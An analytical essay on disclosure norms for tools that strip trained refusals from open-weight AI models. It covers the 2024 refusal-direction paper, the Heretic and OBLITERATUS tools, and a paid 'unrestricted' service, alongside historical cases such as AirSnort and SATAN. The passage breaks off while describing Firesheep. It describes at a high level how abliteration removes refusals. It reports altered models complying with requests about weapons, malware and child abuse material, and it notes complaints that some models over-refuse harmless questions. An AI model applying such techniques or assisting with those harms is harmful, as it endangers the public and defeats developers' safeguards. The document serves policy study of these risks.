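# Publishing tools that remove AI safeguards: how disclosure norms should treat them compared with papers

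## Papers, tools and services: terms and the basic comparison

Disclosure norms are shared rules for what to reveal about a weakness in a technology, to whom and when. People in computer security have long argued about these norms, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. One current dispute concerns AI models that anyone can download. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have published papers on how to remove the refusals, and programmers have published software that does it automatically. The papers and the software rely on much the same knowledge, but far more people can use the software, so the question is whether the norms for releasing it should be stricter.

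The same question came up over wireless networks in 2001. That summer the cryptographers Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described a flaw in the encryption that protected most wireless networks at the time. Experts said the attack was much more efficient than those in two earlier papers, according to eWeek's *Wireless LANs Dealt New Blow*. Adam Stubblefield, an undergraduate intern at AT&T Labs, then tried the attack with the permission of the network's administrator and recovered the master password in just under two hours. He published his results but not his program, because anyone with a wireless card and a basic knowledge of computers could have used it to break into many networks. Jeremy Bruestle and Blake Hegerle did put their own program, AirSnort, on the internet. They had a basic version working after less than 24 hours of programming.

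In *Wireless Networks in Big Trouble*, Delio (2001) reported that some correspondents compared the release to giving guns to children. Others were system administrators who thanked Bruestle for a way to convince their managers that the encryption was insecure. Bruestle admitted that he did not fully understand the paper, and argued that a tool's implications "are much harder to deny than the paper it was based on." The Register's *Tool dumbs down wireless hacking* (2001) predicted that AirSnort would "deskill" break-ins. These claims are compatible because a tool reaches people a paper does not, including both intruders and administrators. The release was riskier because the improved wireless standard was not due until mid-2002 at the earliest. Until then, users who wanted protection had to add another layer of encryption themselves.

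### The forms a method can take

AirSnort and the cryptographers' paper are two points on a scale of ways to release a method. The table lists five, using the removal of AI refusals as the example.

| Form | What the publisher provides | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An account of the weakness and the method, as in a paper | Knowledge of the field, and the skill and time to write working code |
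| Research code | Programs written for the researchers' own experiments | The ability to install, repair and adapt other people's code |
| Packaged tool | A program that makes the technical choices itself | A model to alter, a suitable computer and the patience to follow instructions |
| Ready-made product | An altered model, with its refusals already gone | A download and a computer able to run it |
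| Hosted service | Use of an altered model on someone else's computers | An internet connection, and sometimes money |

A removal tool, such as Heretic, is a packaged program that takes a downloadable model and returns a version that seldom refuses. The skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and practice a person needs to use a published method, falls with each row. A hosted service is the easiest form to use and also the easiest to shut down, because its operator can watch how customers use it and cut them off. Nobody can recall a paper, a program or a model once other people have copies.

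The boundaries between the forms are blurry. Research code with good instructions is close to a packaged tool, and an AI coding agent may be able to turn a description into a program for someone who could not write one. Security researchers use "proof of concept" for any code that shows a weakness can be exploited, from a fragile demonstration to a finished attack.

### Open-weight models and trained refusals

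A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people send requests to its own computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed how such models differ from closed ones: more people have access, users can customise the model more freely and run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use.

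Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are separate from the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them off. Others, called trained refusals, are part of the model's weights because the developer trained it to decline certain requests. Anyone who can change the weights can also change this behavior. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) noted in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people had already fine-tuned (trained further) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

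They also contrasted two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

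### Why software disclosure expects a repair

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, distinguishes several approaches to disclosure. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines full disclosure as publishing everything immediately, including the proof of concept, with little or no warning to the vendor. Supporters say that users deserve to know about flaws in the products they rely on and can then demand action. Publishing full details also makes it easier for other researchers to reproduce the finding.

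Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the weakness, then publishes after a set time. If the vendor does not respond, the finder may publish anyway. CERT/CC prefers coordinated disclosure because, in its view, publishing quickly without a mitigation only exposes the public to attack.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also describes a middle course, called limited disclosure. The finder warns the public but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details, to slow attackers down until a fix is ready and in use. Software security thus already has a practice that treats code more strictly than description, though the restriction is temporary and meant to allow time for a repair.

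*Recital 58* of the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, as reproduced by Prighter, describes coordinated disclosure as a process that lets the manufacturer diagnose and fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one is available.

Recent changes have shortened the wait without removing this expectation. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, adopted a rule of publishing 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy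 timelines* (2026) cut that company's standard period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Anthropic, the older norms were based on two assumptions that no longer hold, that fixes are made at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw. Both organisations hope that a deadline will make vendors fix flaws faster.

A disclosure deadline is much less useful when the weakness is in an open-weight model, because the developer can train its next model differently but cannot update the copies people already have.

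### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked how far the lessons of software security apply to AI. They were responding to OpenAI's 2019 decision to release GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages, withholding the larger versions at first. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Its critics drew on computer security too, but to argue for openness.

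Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They also gain little if they cannot understand the publication or lack the other things needed to act on it. The defenders' gain depends on the same two factors. It also depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread to everyone who needs it.

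Software flaws are often easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. With refusal removal, the obstacle is instead that nobody can update the existing copies of a model, but this weakens the case for disclosure in the same way.

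Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it alone. Easy-to-use exploit code extends this zone to people with very little expertise. A skilled attacker can rebuild the code from the paper, so the code mainly benefits less skilled people. But leaving it out also makes the work harder for less skilled defenders, the people who thanked Bruestle.

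### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step test for open models:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open models add to this.
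5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The test's results differ by harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws low in early 2024, because such tools had long existed and defenders used them too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software could already produce these images, but a model adapted for the purpose made the work much easier for non-experts, so the added risk depended on how easy the tool was to use as much as on the knowledge it contained.

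The evidence for such judgements has usually been thin. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left parts of the test incomplete. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with what is already available. The test's designers also acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

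The baseline is more contentious. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accepted marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but objected to AI companies using their competitors' models as the baseline, because each small increase in risk may look acceptable while the total climbs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as "a slippery slope".

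Shevlane and Dafoe had gone further, arguing that researchers should consider whether attackers might discover something themselves, but not whether another researcher might soon publish it. They said researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

### A formula for added misuse

A simple formula shows how much depends on the baseline:

**Added misuse = M × (s₁ − s₀) × c**

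M is the number of people motivated to cause a particular harm. The share of them able to use the method is s₀ without the release and s₁ with it. The last term, c, is the chance that someone who can use the method only because of the release completes the remaining steps to harm, such as obtaining materials or getting past other defences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people want to misuse a model that refuses to help them. A paper on removing refusals enables 1 of them, and a removal tool enables 60. If c is one in ten and nothing else is available, the paper leads to 0.1 expected cases of misuse and the tool to 6. Now suppose 55 of the 60 could already download an altered model. The tool then adds only 5 people, or half an expected case. The paper probably adds nobody, since the one person able to use it could probably have downloaded the altered model too.

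| Situation | People the tool adds | Expected misuse it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else available | 60 | 6 |
| Paper already public | 59 | 5.9 |
| Altered model already available to 55 | 5 | 0.5 |

Several things could change the result. A paper can lead to a tool, as the wireless paper did. If there is a 50% chance that a reader of the paper builds and releases the tool, the paper enables 1 person directly and 29.5 more on average, which makes the gap between the paper and the tool much smaller. The value of c also varies with the harm and the person. Somebody who needs a packaged tool may be more likely to fail at later steps, and for biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that access to information might not be the major barrier. For a harm that consists of little more than the model's output, c could be close to one.

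The figure of 55 can also change, because it applies to one model at one time. When a developer releases a new, more capable open-weight model, no altered version exists until somebody makes one, possibly with a tool. If so, the tool is partly responsible for the altered models that make it look harmless.

The baseline also depends on who is deciding. A programmer choosing whether to release one more tool today, when altered models can already be downloaded, can reasonably count 5 people. A research community or hosting platform choosing one rule for both tools and altered models should count up to 59, as long as most publishers would follow the rule. If enough would ignore it, the number falls back towards 5.

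## Removing refusals from open models: from a 2024 paper to a paid service

Tools for removing refusals grew out of research into how language models work internally. In early 2024 a group led by Andy Arditi was trying to trace the mechanism that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. Neel Nanda, the project's main supervisor, later recalled that removing refusals was a fallback idea, which Arditi put together from partial results. Within two and a half years, other people had turned the idea into tutorials, free programs, thousands of altered models and a paid service.

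### The 2024 paper

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues announced their finding in an April 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and published the full results that June in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Each of the 13 open-weight models they studied had a pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusal, and editing the weights to suppress that pattern produced a model that seldom refused. They tried 100 harmful requests on each model, and the original models refused nearly all of them.

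The researchers also ran standard tests to check whether removing refusals had damaged the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, scored 79.9% on a broad test of knowledge before the change and 79.8% after it. The exception was a test of truthfulness, on which the largest model in each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points. The researchers thought this might be because the test includes subjects that models often refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories.

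In the April post, the researchers considered whether publishing a new way to remove refusals did more good than harm. They thought it added no new risk, because other teams had already shown that fine-tuning on malicious examples removes refusals cheaply, and the developers of every model in the study had also published a version without safety training. They also thought that evidence that trained refusals are fragile could help developers decide whether to release more powerful models openly, and might prompt someone to invent sturdier safeguards.

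By June they had conceded slightly more, acknowledging that their method was simpler than fine-tuning, which needs a collection of harmful examples. They estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model would cost under $5 in computing, and wrote that it "marginally lowers the bar" but does not substantially change the risk of releasing models openly.

This reasoning looks mainly at whether attackers could already remove refusals. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of attackers and defenders also depends on how many people could use the old method and how many more can use the new one. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda wrote that he had expected anyone who really wanted an altered model to make one by fine-tuning, and that one such person would be enough because everyone else could download the result. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, because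 there was real demand for the new method. He guessed that it spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software libraries and tutorials for it. He thought this mattered most to open-source developers with few resources.

Nanda still believes that altered models would have existed without the paper, and that the paper's influence on research outweighs its other effects. He had hoped the paper would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether that led to any change.

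His account supports treating the later tutorials and programs as a separate cause, since he guessed that they accounted for part of the demand. But the April post included a demonstration that readers could run, and the June paper linked to the researchers' code, so anyone writing a tutorial could start from a working program rather than only a description.

### From tutorials to packaged tools

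Enthusiasts call the adapted technique "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", according to the law firm Akerman. In 2024 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, listed about 600 abliterated models, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory. He was probably exaggerating, since many altered models were already in circulation, but making them did take some technical skill and patience.

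In 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German software developer living in India, released Heretic, a tool that automates the removal of refusals. Akerman notes that the underlying research had been public since 2024, but Heretic removed the need for specialist knowledge. A user types two lines of instructions, and the altered model can be ready within minutes.

Heretic attracted little attention until February 2026, when its popularity began to rise steeply. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reported that by 17 April about 17,800 users of GitHub, the website where programmers share code, had bookmarked the project. Users had also made 1,781 "forks", separate copies of the code that their owners can change. At one point the project topped GitHub's list of trending software.

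A second toolkit, OBLITERATUS, appeared at about the same time. Its developer, who goes by elder_plinius, announced it on 13 February 2026 and published its code on 5 March, according to Positive Technologies' *A tool for bypassing LLM censorship has been released publicly* (2026). It includes tests of whether an alteration has worked. It also has a web interface on Hugging Face, so some users may not need to install anything.

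The tool's developer, Weidmann, justified releasing it in one sentence, "Every open-weight model release is also an uncensored model release." This is a nearly accurate warning to companies that publish models. Weidmann has said that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. But it is a weaker defence of removal tools, because those tools help to make the claim true.

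### The test by Alice and the Financial Times

Orr, Alice's chief technology officer, described the company's first test in that April post. His team used Heretic to alter six models, then gave the original and altered versions 110 dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The originals consistently refused, while the altered versions complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. The altered version of Nvidia's Nemotron complied with every request, all of which the original had refused. Orr concluded that the strength of a model's original safety training did not affect the result.

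That conclusion rests on a few fairly small models. The company's full report, Alice (2026), lists five models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, while Orr's post lists six. The 2024 paper covered models more than twice as large, so it is better evidence that size offers no protection.

On 25 May 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room. It also wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code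 for stealing credit card details.

The ten-minute result is strong evidence that removing refusals takes little skill, since a newspaper did it with a free program. Alice sells safety services, so it has a commercial interest in public concern, but this result doesn't depend on Alice's judgement.

There is much less evidence that the models add danger. Neither Orr nor the newspaper compared the models' answers with what a person could find in a library or through a search engine, and neither reported whether experts had checked the answers for accuracy. Ordinary reference works list lethal doses of well-known poisons, so the model's answer mainly confirmed that the refusals had gone. The comparison matters less for the stories about child abuse, because the stories are harmful in themselves.

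Coordinated disclosure would have meant notifying Meta, Google and GitHub first, but Alice told none of them before it shared its findings with the newspaper. Advance notice could not have fixed the copies of Llama and Gemma that people already had. GitHub could have removed Heretic, but the program was already well known, and Alice's own post had been online for five weeks. The companies did lose a chance to check the results before reporters called.

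The companies' replies suggest that they learned little from the article. Google told the newspaper that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it rigorously evaluates its open models before launch. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could merely be used to develop them, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Meta, which sent the Heretic project a legal notice, declined to comment. A person close to the company said Meta assesses what its open models can do and doesn't release any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds ways to reduce that risk sufficiently.

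Google and Meta both pointed to checks before release in their answers. When a company knows that its model's refusals can be removed, the useful check is to test the model without them, because some people will use that version. Neither company made clear in its reply whether it does this.

### What the counts can show

Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Other counts from the same spring differ.

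| Source | Date | What it counted | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 | Not given |
| Alice | April 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face | Over 4,800 | Over 3.5 million |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 | 13 million |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 | Not given |

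Weidmann's figures include fewer models than Alice's but nearly four times as many downloads. The two sets of figures may not cover the same models, since a model made with Heretic doesn't have to carry the "abliterated" tag. It would be unwise to treat either set as more than a rough estimate.

The number of abliterated models grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of that Heretic caused. Tutorials were already spreading the technique, developers were releasing more open-weight models, and Heretic became popular only in the last few months of the period. Several people may also have altered the same model, which adds to the count without giving anyone a new capability.

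Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model or how often they use it to cause harm. One user may download a model several times, or download ten models and use none. Nanda noted that only three of roughly 5,000 abliterated models had more than 100,000 downloads each, so most of these models probably have few users. Even a regular user may only want fiction that the original model refused to write.

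If Weidmann's numbers are accurate, though, each altered model has been downloaded about 3,700 times on average, so most people who obtained one never ran Heretic themselves. A stricter norm for removal tools would directly affect a few thousand makers at most, while a norm for the sites that host altered models would reach far more people. The tool still affects people who only download altered models, because it determines how quickly an altered version of a new model appears and whether anyone bothers to alter the less popular ones.

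Direct evidence of misuse is anecdotal. WYSU lists several accounts on the social network X whose owners described making pornography with abliterated models. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, Alice found a user who wanted help with scam calls and another who recommended Heretic. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about altered models, but not that anyone has completed a crime that would otherwise have failed.

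Better evidence will be hard to collect. People run these models on their own computers, often without an internet connection, so neither the developer nor Weidmann could see what they asked. The lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### A paid service

Abliteration, a company based in Palo Alto and founded in 2025, sells access to altered models through its website, Abliteration.ai. On 31 August 2026 it launched a model made from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported that the company promises AI that "doesn't say no". A spokesperson said, however, that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

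The company also advertises that removing the refusals leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. The 2024 paper's tests make this plausible, but they covered much older models and showed a drop in truthfulness. Positive Technologies warns that changing a model's weights can make its answers worse or introduce made-up facts.

A cheaper version, this one built from a DeepSeek model, followed on 23 October. The company described it as an alternative for "product owners and defenders" who need models with strong cybersecurity skills. Researchers had just disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that roughly seven in ten websites use, and developers were hurrying to protect their systems. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, Wright (2026) pointed out that defenders might not be the only customers and cited a September test by TechCrunch,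 in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in a browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

Anthropic independently examined the same base model, GLM-5.3. It reported in late September that after its researchers removed the safeguards with abliteration and other techniques, the model failed every test of whether it would refuse dubious requests. The company thought governments and other groups would likely use models like GLM-5.3 "to cause real-world harm." Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its finding about the refusals agrees with Alice's and concerns a much more recent model.

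### The arguments for and against

Weidmann objected mainly to who sets the limits. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compared an AI model to a search engine and considered criminal use an unavoidable consequence of its being a tool. He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structures forever."

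A more practical argument for altered models is that ordinary ones sometimes refuse harmless requests. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology, and Wright thinks Abliteration is aiming at people like them. Security testers have a related problem, because they attack systems with the owners' permission but their requests for help can look just like a criminal's. Some of the critics accept this. Schwartz told NPR that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

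Hunter was more concerned about the encouragement altered models give users than about the information. He described models that responded to a bomb plot with cheerful enthusiasm, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social contact. This is a reasonable objection to Weidmann's comparison with a search engine, which lists pages but doesn't encourage the user. Nobody has yet measured how often such encouragement changes what a person does.

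Critics also stress that nobody can undo a release. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that safeguards are probably removable from every open-weight model, which makes releasing such a model "potentially catastrophically irreversible". On this view, a model's capabilities limit how much it could help a terrorist, and its safeguards determine how much of that help it actually gives, so if anyone can remove the safeguards, only the capabilities matter.

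Reactions to the paid service were angrier. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the GLM-5.3 release a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered models. NCITE had already demonstrated abliterated models to members of Congress in April. Afterwards, Representative Andy Ogles spoke of software available "on kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get these models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets.

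The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Needless refusals are a good reason to want a model that refuses less often, but a weak reason to want one that helps with nearly anything. Abliteration seems to accept this in part, since it kept two prohibitions of its own. Gated release to people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked could meet the needs of security testers. Weidmann's argument about power is harder to satisfy, because whoever controlled access would probably be one of the companies or governments he distrusted. Anyone who shares that distrust will want the tool to be public even if it does some harm, but someone who thinks a single catastrophic misuse is plausible will find that risk unacceptable.

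Most of the critics' proposals address how models are tested and hosted, not papers or tools. The Combating Terrorism Center wants specialists in each field to design public safety tests and developers to test how well a model resists abliteration before they release it. It also wants legal duties for companies that run models for customers. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can restrict models trained for harmful purposes. Weidmann worked on keeping Heretic available in case platforms removed abliterated models.

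### A program compared with a hosted service

Both Heretic and Abliteration.ai give people models that seldom refuse, but they differ in who controls what the models refuse. Weidmann could have written Heretic to preserve some refusals, but because the code is open, any user could have deleted that restriction or shared a copy without it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce its limits for as long as it wants.

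Some results in the 2024 paper suggest that such limits can work even after a model's trained refusals are removed. Meta supplied its Llama 2 models with standing instructions to avoid harmful content. The altered 70-billion-parameter model complied with about 4% of harmful requests with those instructions and 63% without them. The instructions supplied with the Qwen models gave no explicit guidance about harm and made little difference. A hosting company can attach such instructions to every request and add filters that its customers cannot switch off.

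A host can also keep records, which would help it notice a customer planning an attack and help the police investigate afterwards. Abliteration has given up at least part of this advantage. It advertised its October model with "zero input/output retention", which presumably means it stores neither requests nor answers. Honest customers have good reasons to want this, because a security tester's requests may describe flaws nobody has fixed yet. The company could still screen requests as they arrive and identify customers from their payments, but it is unclear whether it does either.

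Cutting off a customer is less effective when the customer has alternatives. Someone who loses an account can download another person's altered version of the same open-weight model, if they have a computer that can run it. The most capable open-weight models are too large for ordinary home computers, so losing an account matters most to people who want those models and can't afford the equipment, and hardly matters for small models. A rule for hosts would therefore be most useful for the most capable models, which could also do the most damage if misused.

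### The end of Weidmann's work on Heretic

Weidmann's work on Heretic ended in November 2026. He published his last post on GitHub on 28 November, and police found him dead at his home the next day, according to Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* (2026). In the post, he compared AI to a lens through which people may come to see everything, and argued that they should shape it for themselves.

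If he stops working on the program, anyone with a copy can keep using it, and the owner of any of the 1,781 forks that existed in April can change the code. The existing version may not work with new kinds of models, so somebody will probably have to update it from time to time.

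## SATAN and Firesheep: known weaknesses made easy to exploit

People who release an easy attack tool often argue that it will force somebody to fix a weakness that has persisted despite papers and warnings. Two well-known tools allow a fairly clean test of this argument, because neither contained a new attack and both mainly made existing techniques easier to use. SATAN, released in 1995, searched computer networks for flaws that experts had already described. Firesheep, released in 2010, took over people's website accounts by a method that was at least six years old.

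### From a paper to a point-and-click scanner

Dan Farmer, an American security specialist, and Wietse Venema, of Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, posted the paper *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* online in December 1993. They wanted to show administrators how dangerous it was to ignore basic precautions. While working on the paper, they wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It contacted each computer on a network, checked for about ten known flaws and gave instructions for fixing any it found.

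All of these flaws were public, but The Independent explained that the information was hard to find and collate, so in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. An earlier program that collected it, Christopher Klaus's Internet Security Scanner (ISS), had been available for about two years. In *A Look at SATAN* (1995), written for the US Department of Energy's incident response team, Fisher noted that the public version of ISS made fewer checks than SATAN and had no user interface, while SATAN users could point and click in a web browser.

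Farmer and Venema limited what they released. SATAN looked for weaknesses but did not exploit them, unlike later frameworks such as Metasploit, which package working attacks. In a message that Dietz (1995) reproduced in *Summary*, Venema called SATAN a "two-edged sword" and said intruders already had more capable tools. He added that he and Farmer had such tools too but did not intend to give them to the world at large. This limit was weaker than it sounds, because users could easily add their own attacks to SATAN.

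### The predictions and the warnings

The plan to release SATAN to everyone caused an outcry. Farmer later collected some of the reactions on his website as *Quotes about SATAN*, presumably choosing the most excitable. One, from the Los Angeles Times, compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, and AirSnort's critics would make a similar comparison six years later. Another, from the San Jose Mercury News, compared it to distributing rocket launchers through schools and libraries. Farmer's employer, the computer maker Silicon Graphics, fired him after coming under considerable pressure to discipline him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*.

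Farmer, by contrast, told the Associated Press in *Computer security threatened by new program* that he thought abuse would decrease because people could make better decisions about security. Tom Perrine of the San Diego Supercomputer Center gave a fuller argument in the RISKS Digest (1995), an online forum on computer risks. He said organisations that had ignored the flaws would now know that anyone could find them, and might face lawsuits if they still did nothing. Perrine cited Crack, a password-guessing program, as a precedent. He said many people believed that it had forced sites to stop using ordinary words as passwords, and that the cracking of stolen password files had almost disappeared since.

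The second half of that claim was wrong, or at least premature. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, found password cracking in 448 of the 4,299 incidents reported to CERT/CC, and password-cracking tools still appeared in the records in December 1995.

Defenders got more warning of SATAN than they would of most tools. Farmer and Venema gave it to selected experts on 24 February 1995, gave it to selected major sites and published the documentation on 15 March, and released the program to everyone on 5 April. CERT/CC, which had received an advance copy, published *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) two days before the release. It listed the flaws SATAN checked for, with the existing advice on each, and recommended free programs that administrators could use to check their own systems. The Department of Energy's team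 wrote another free program, Courtney, to detect SATAN scans.

CERT/CC, which also described the danger more precisely than the newspapers had, said the flaws were not new, but an easy, widely available tool for finding them raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. Fisher thought a system's safety would depend on who used SATAN on it first. He added that some of the flaws did not yet have a satisfactory fix, so even a diligent administrator could not always protect a system by running SATAN first.

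Early versions of SATAN also reached people other than defenders. Klaus wrote in March 1995 that they had been circulating in the "computer underground" for a while. Howard's data support this, since the first incident in which CERT/CC recorded SATAN dates from September 1994. Staged release works best when everyone with early access keeps the program secret, but someone had apparently shared SATAN.

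### What happened after the release

Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived. He thought the tool suited intruders badly because it needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, and other software that many of them could not install. If he was right, SATAN was easy to use for an administrator with a good workstation but awkward for a novice intruder. However, Klaus was promoting a new version of his own scanner in the same message, and two days after the release was too soon to judge.

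According to Howard's figures, CERT/CC recorded 1,280 incidents in 1994 and 1,277 in 1995, after several years of growth of at least 41% a year. This is good evidence against the predicted catastrophe but weak evidence that SATAN made anyone safer, because the monthly number had peaked at around 140 early in 1994, a year before the release, and was already falling.

SATAN appears in 21 incidents and ISS in 93, but ISS had been in the records since February 1993. Per month of public availability, the two appear about equally often. Both counts are probably too low, since fewer than a fifth of the records mention any tool. CERT/CC's own annual count, which was made differently, rose slightly from 2,341 to 2,412. CERT/CC attributed the slower growth partly to sites handling incidents themselves or reporting them to other teams, so intrusions may have risen more than reports did.

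The claim that SATAN would force repairs held up less well. In November and December 1996, about 20 months after the release, Farmer scanned roughly 2,200 computers using SATAN and some additional tests. He gave the results in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the final part of his survey report, *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (1996).

| Computers scanned | Number | Possibly vulnerable | Of which seriously |
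|---|---|---|---|
| Websites of banks, newspapers, federal agencies and other prominent organisations | 1,734 | 65% | 31% |
| Chosen at random | 469 | 33% | 17% |

Farmer regarded a seriously vulnerable computer as essentially open to any attacker. He warned that his figures were upper limits and that this was not a definitive statistical survey. There was no earlier survey to compare it with, so SATAN may have prompted many repairs even though these computers remained exposed. The results do rule out the strong version of the argument, that a famous, free tool leaves administrators no choice but to act. Many administrators weren't watching for scans. Anyone running Courtney would have noticed them, but Farmer reported in *Testing methodology* that he received only three emails about his.

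Farmer attributed this to organisations rushing onto the internet without the staff or knowledge to protect themselves. Other companies often ran their websites for them, and customers rarely asked about security. He concluded that the only real long-term remedy was for makers of operating systems and programs to ship safer products. SATAN had mostly put pressure on thousands of separate administrators, each of whom could repair only their own machines.

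### Firesheep and the unencrypted cookie

Firesheep put pressure on far fewer people. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a small piece of text called a cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request so that the site recognises them. In 2010 most big sites encrypted the password but not the traffic that followed, so anyone within range on an open wifi network could copy the cookie and use the account. The remedy was to encrypt the whole visit using the HTTPS standard.

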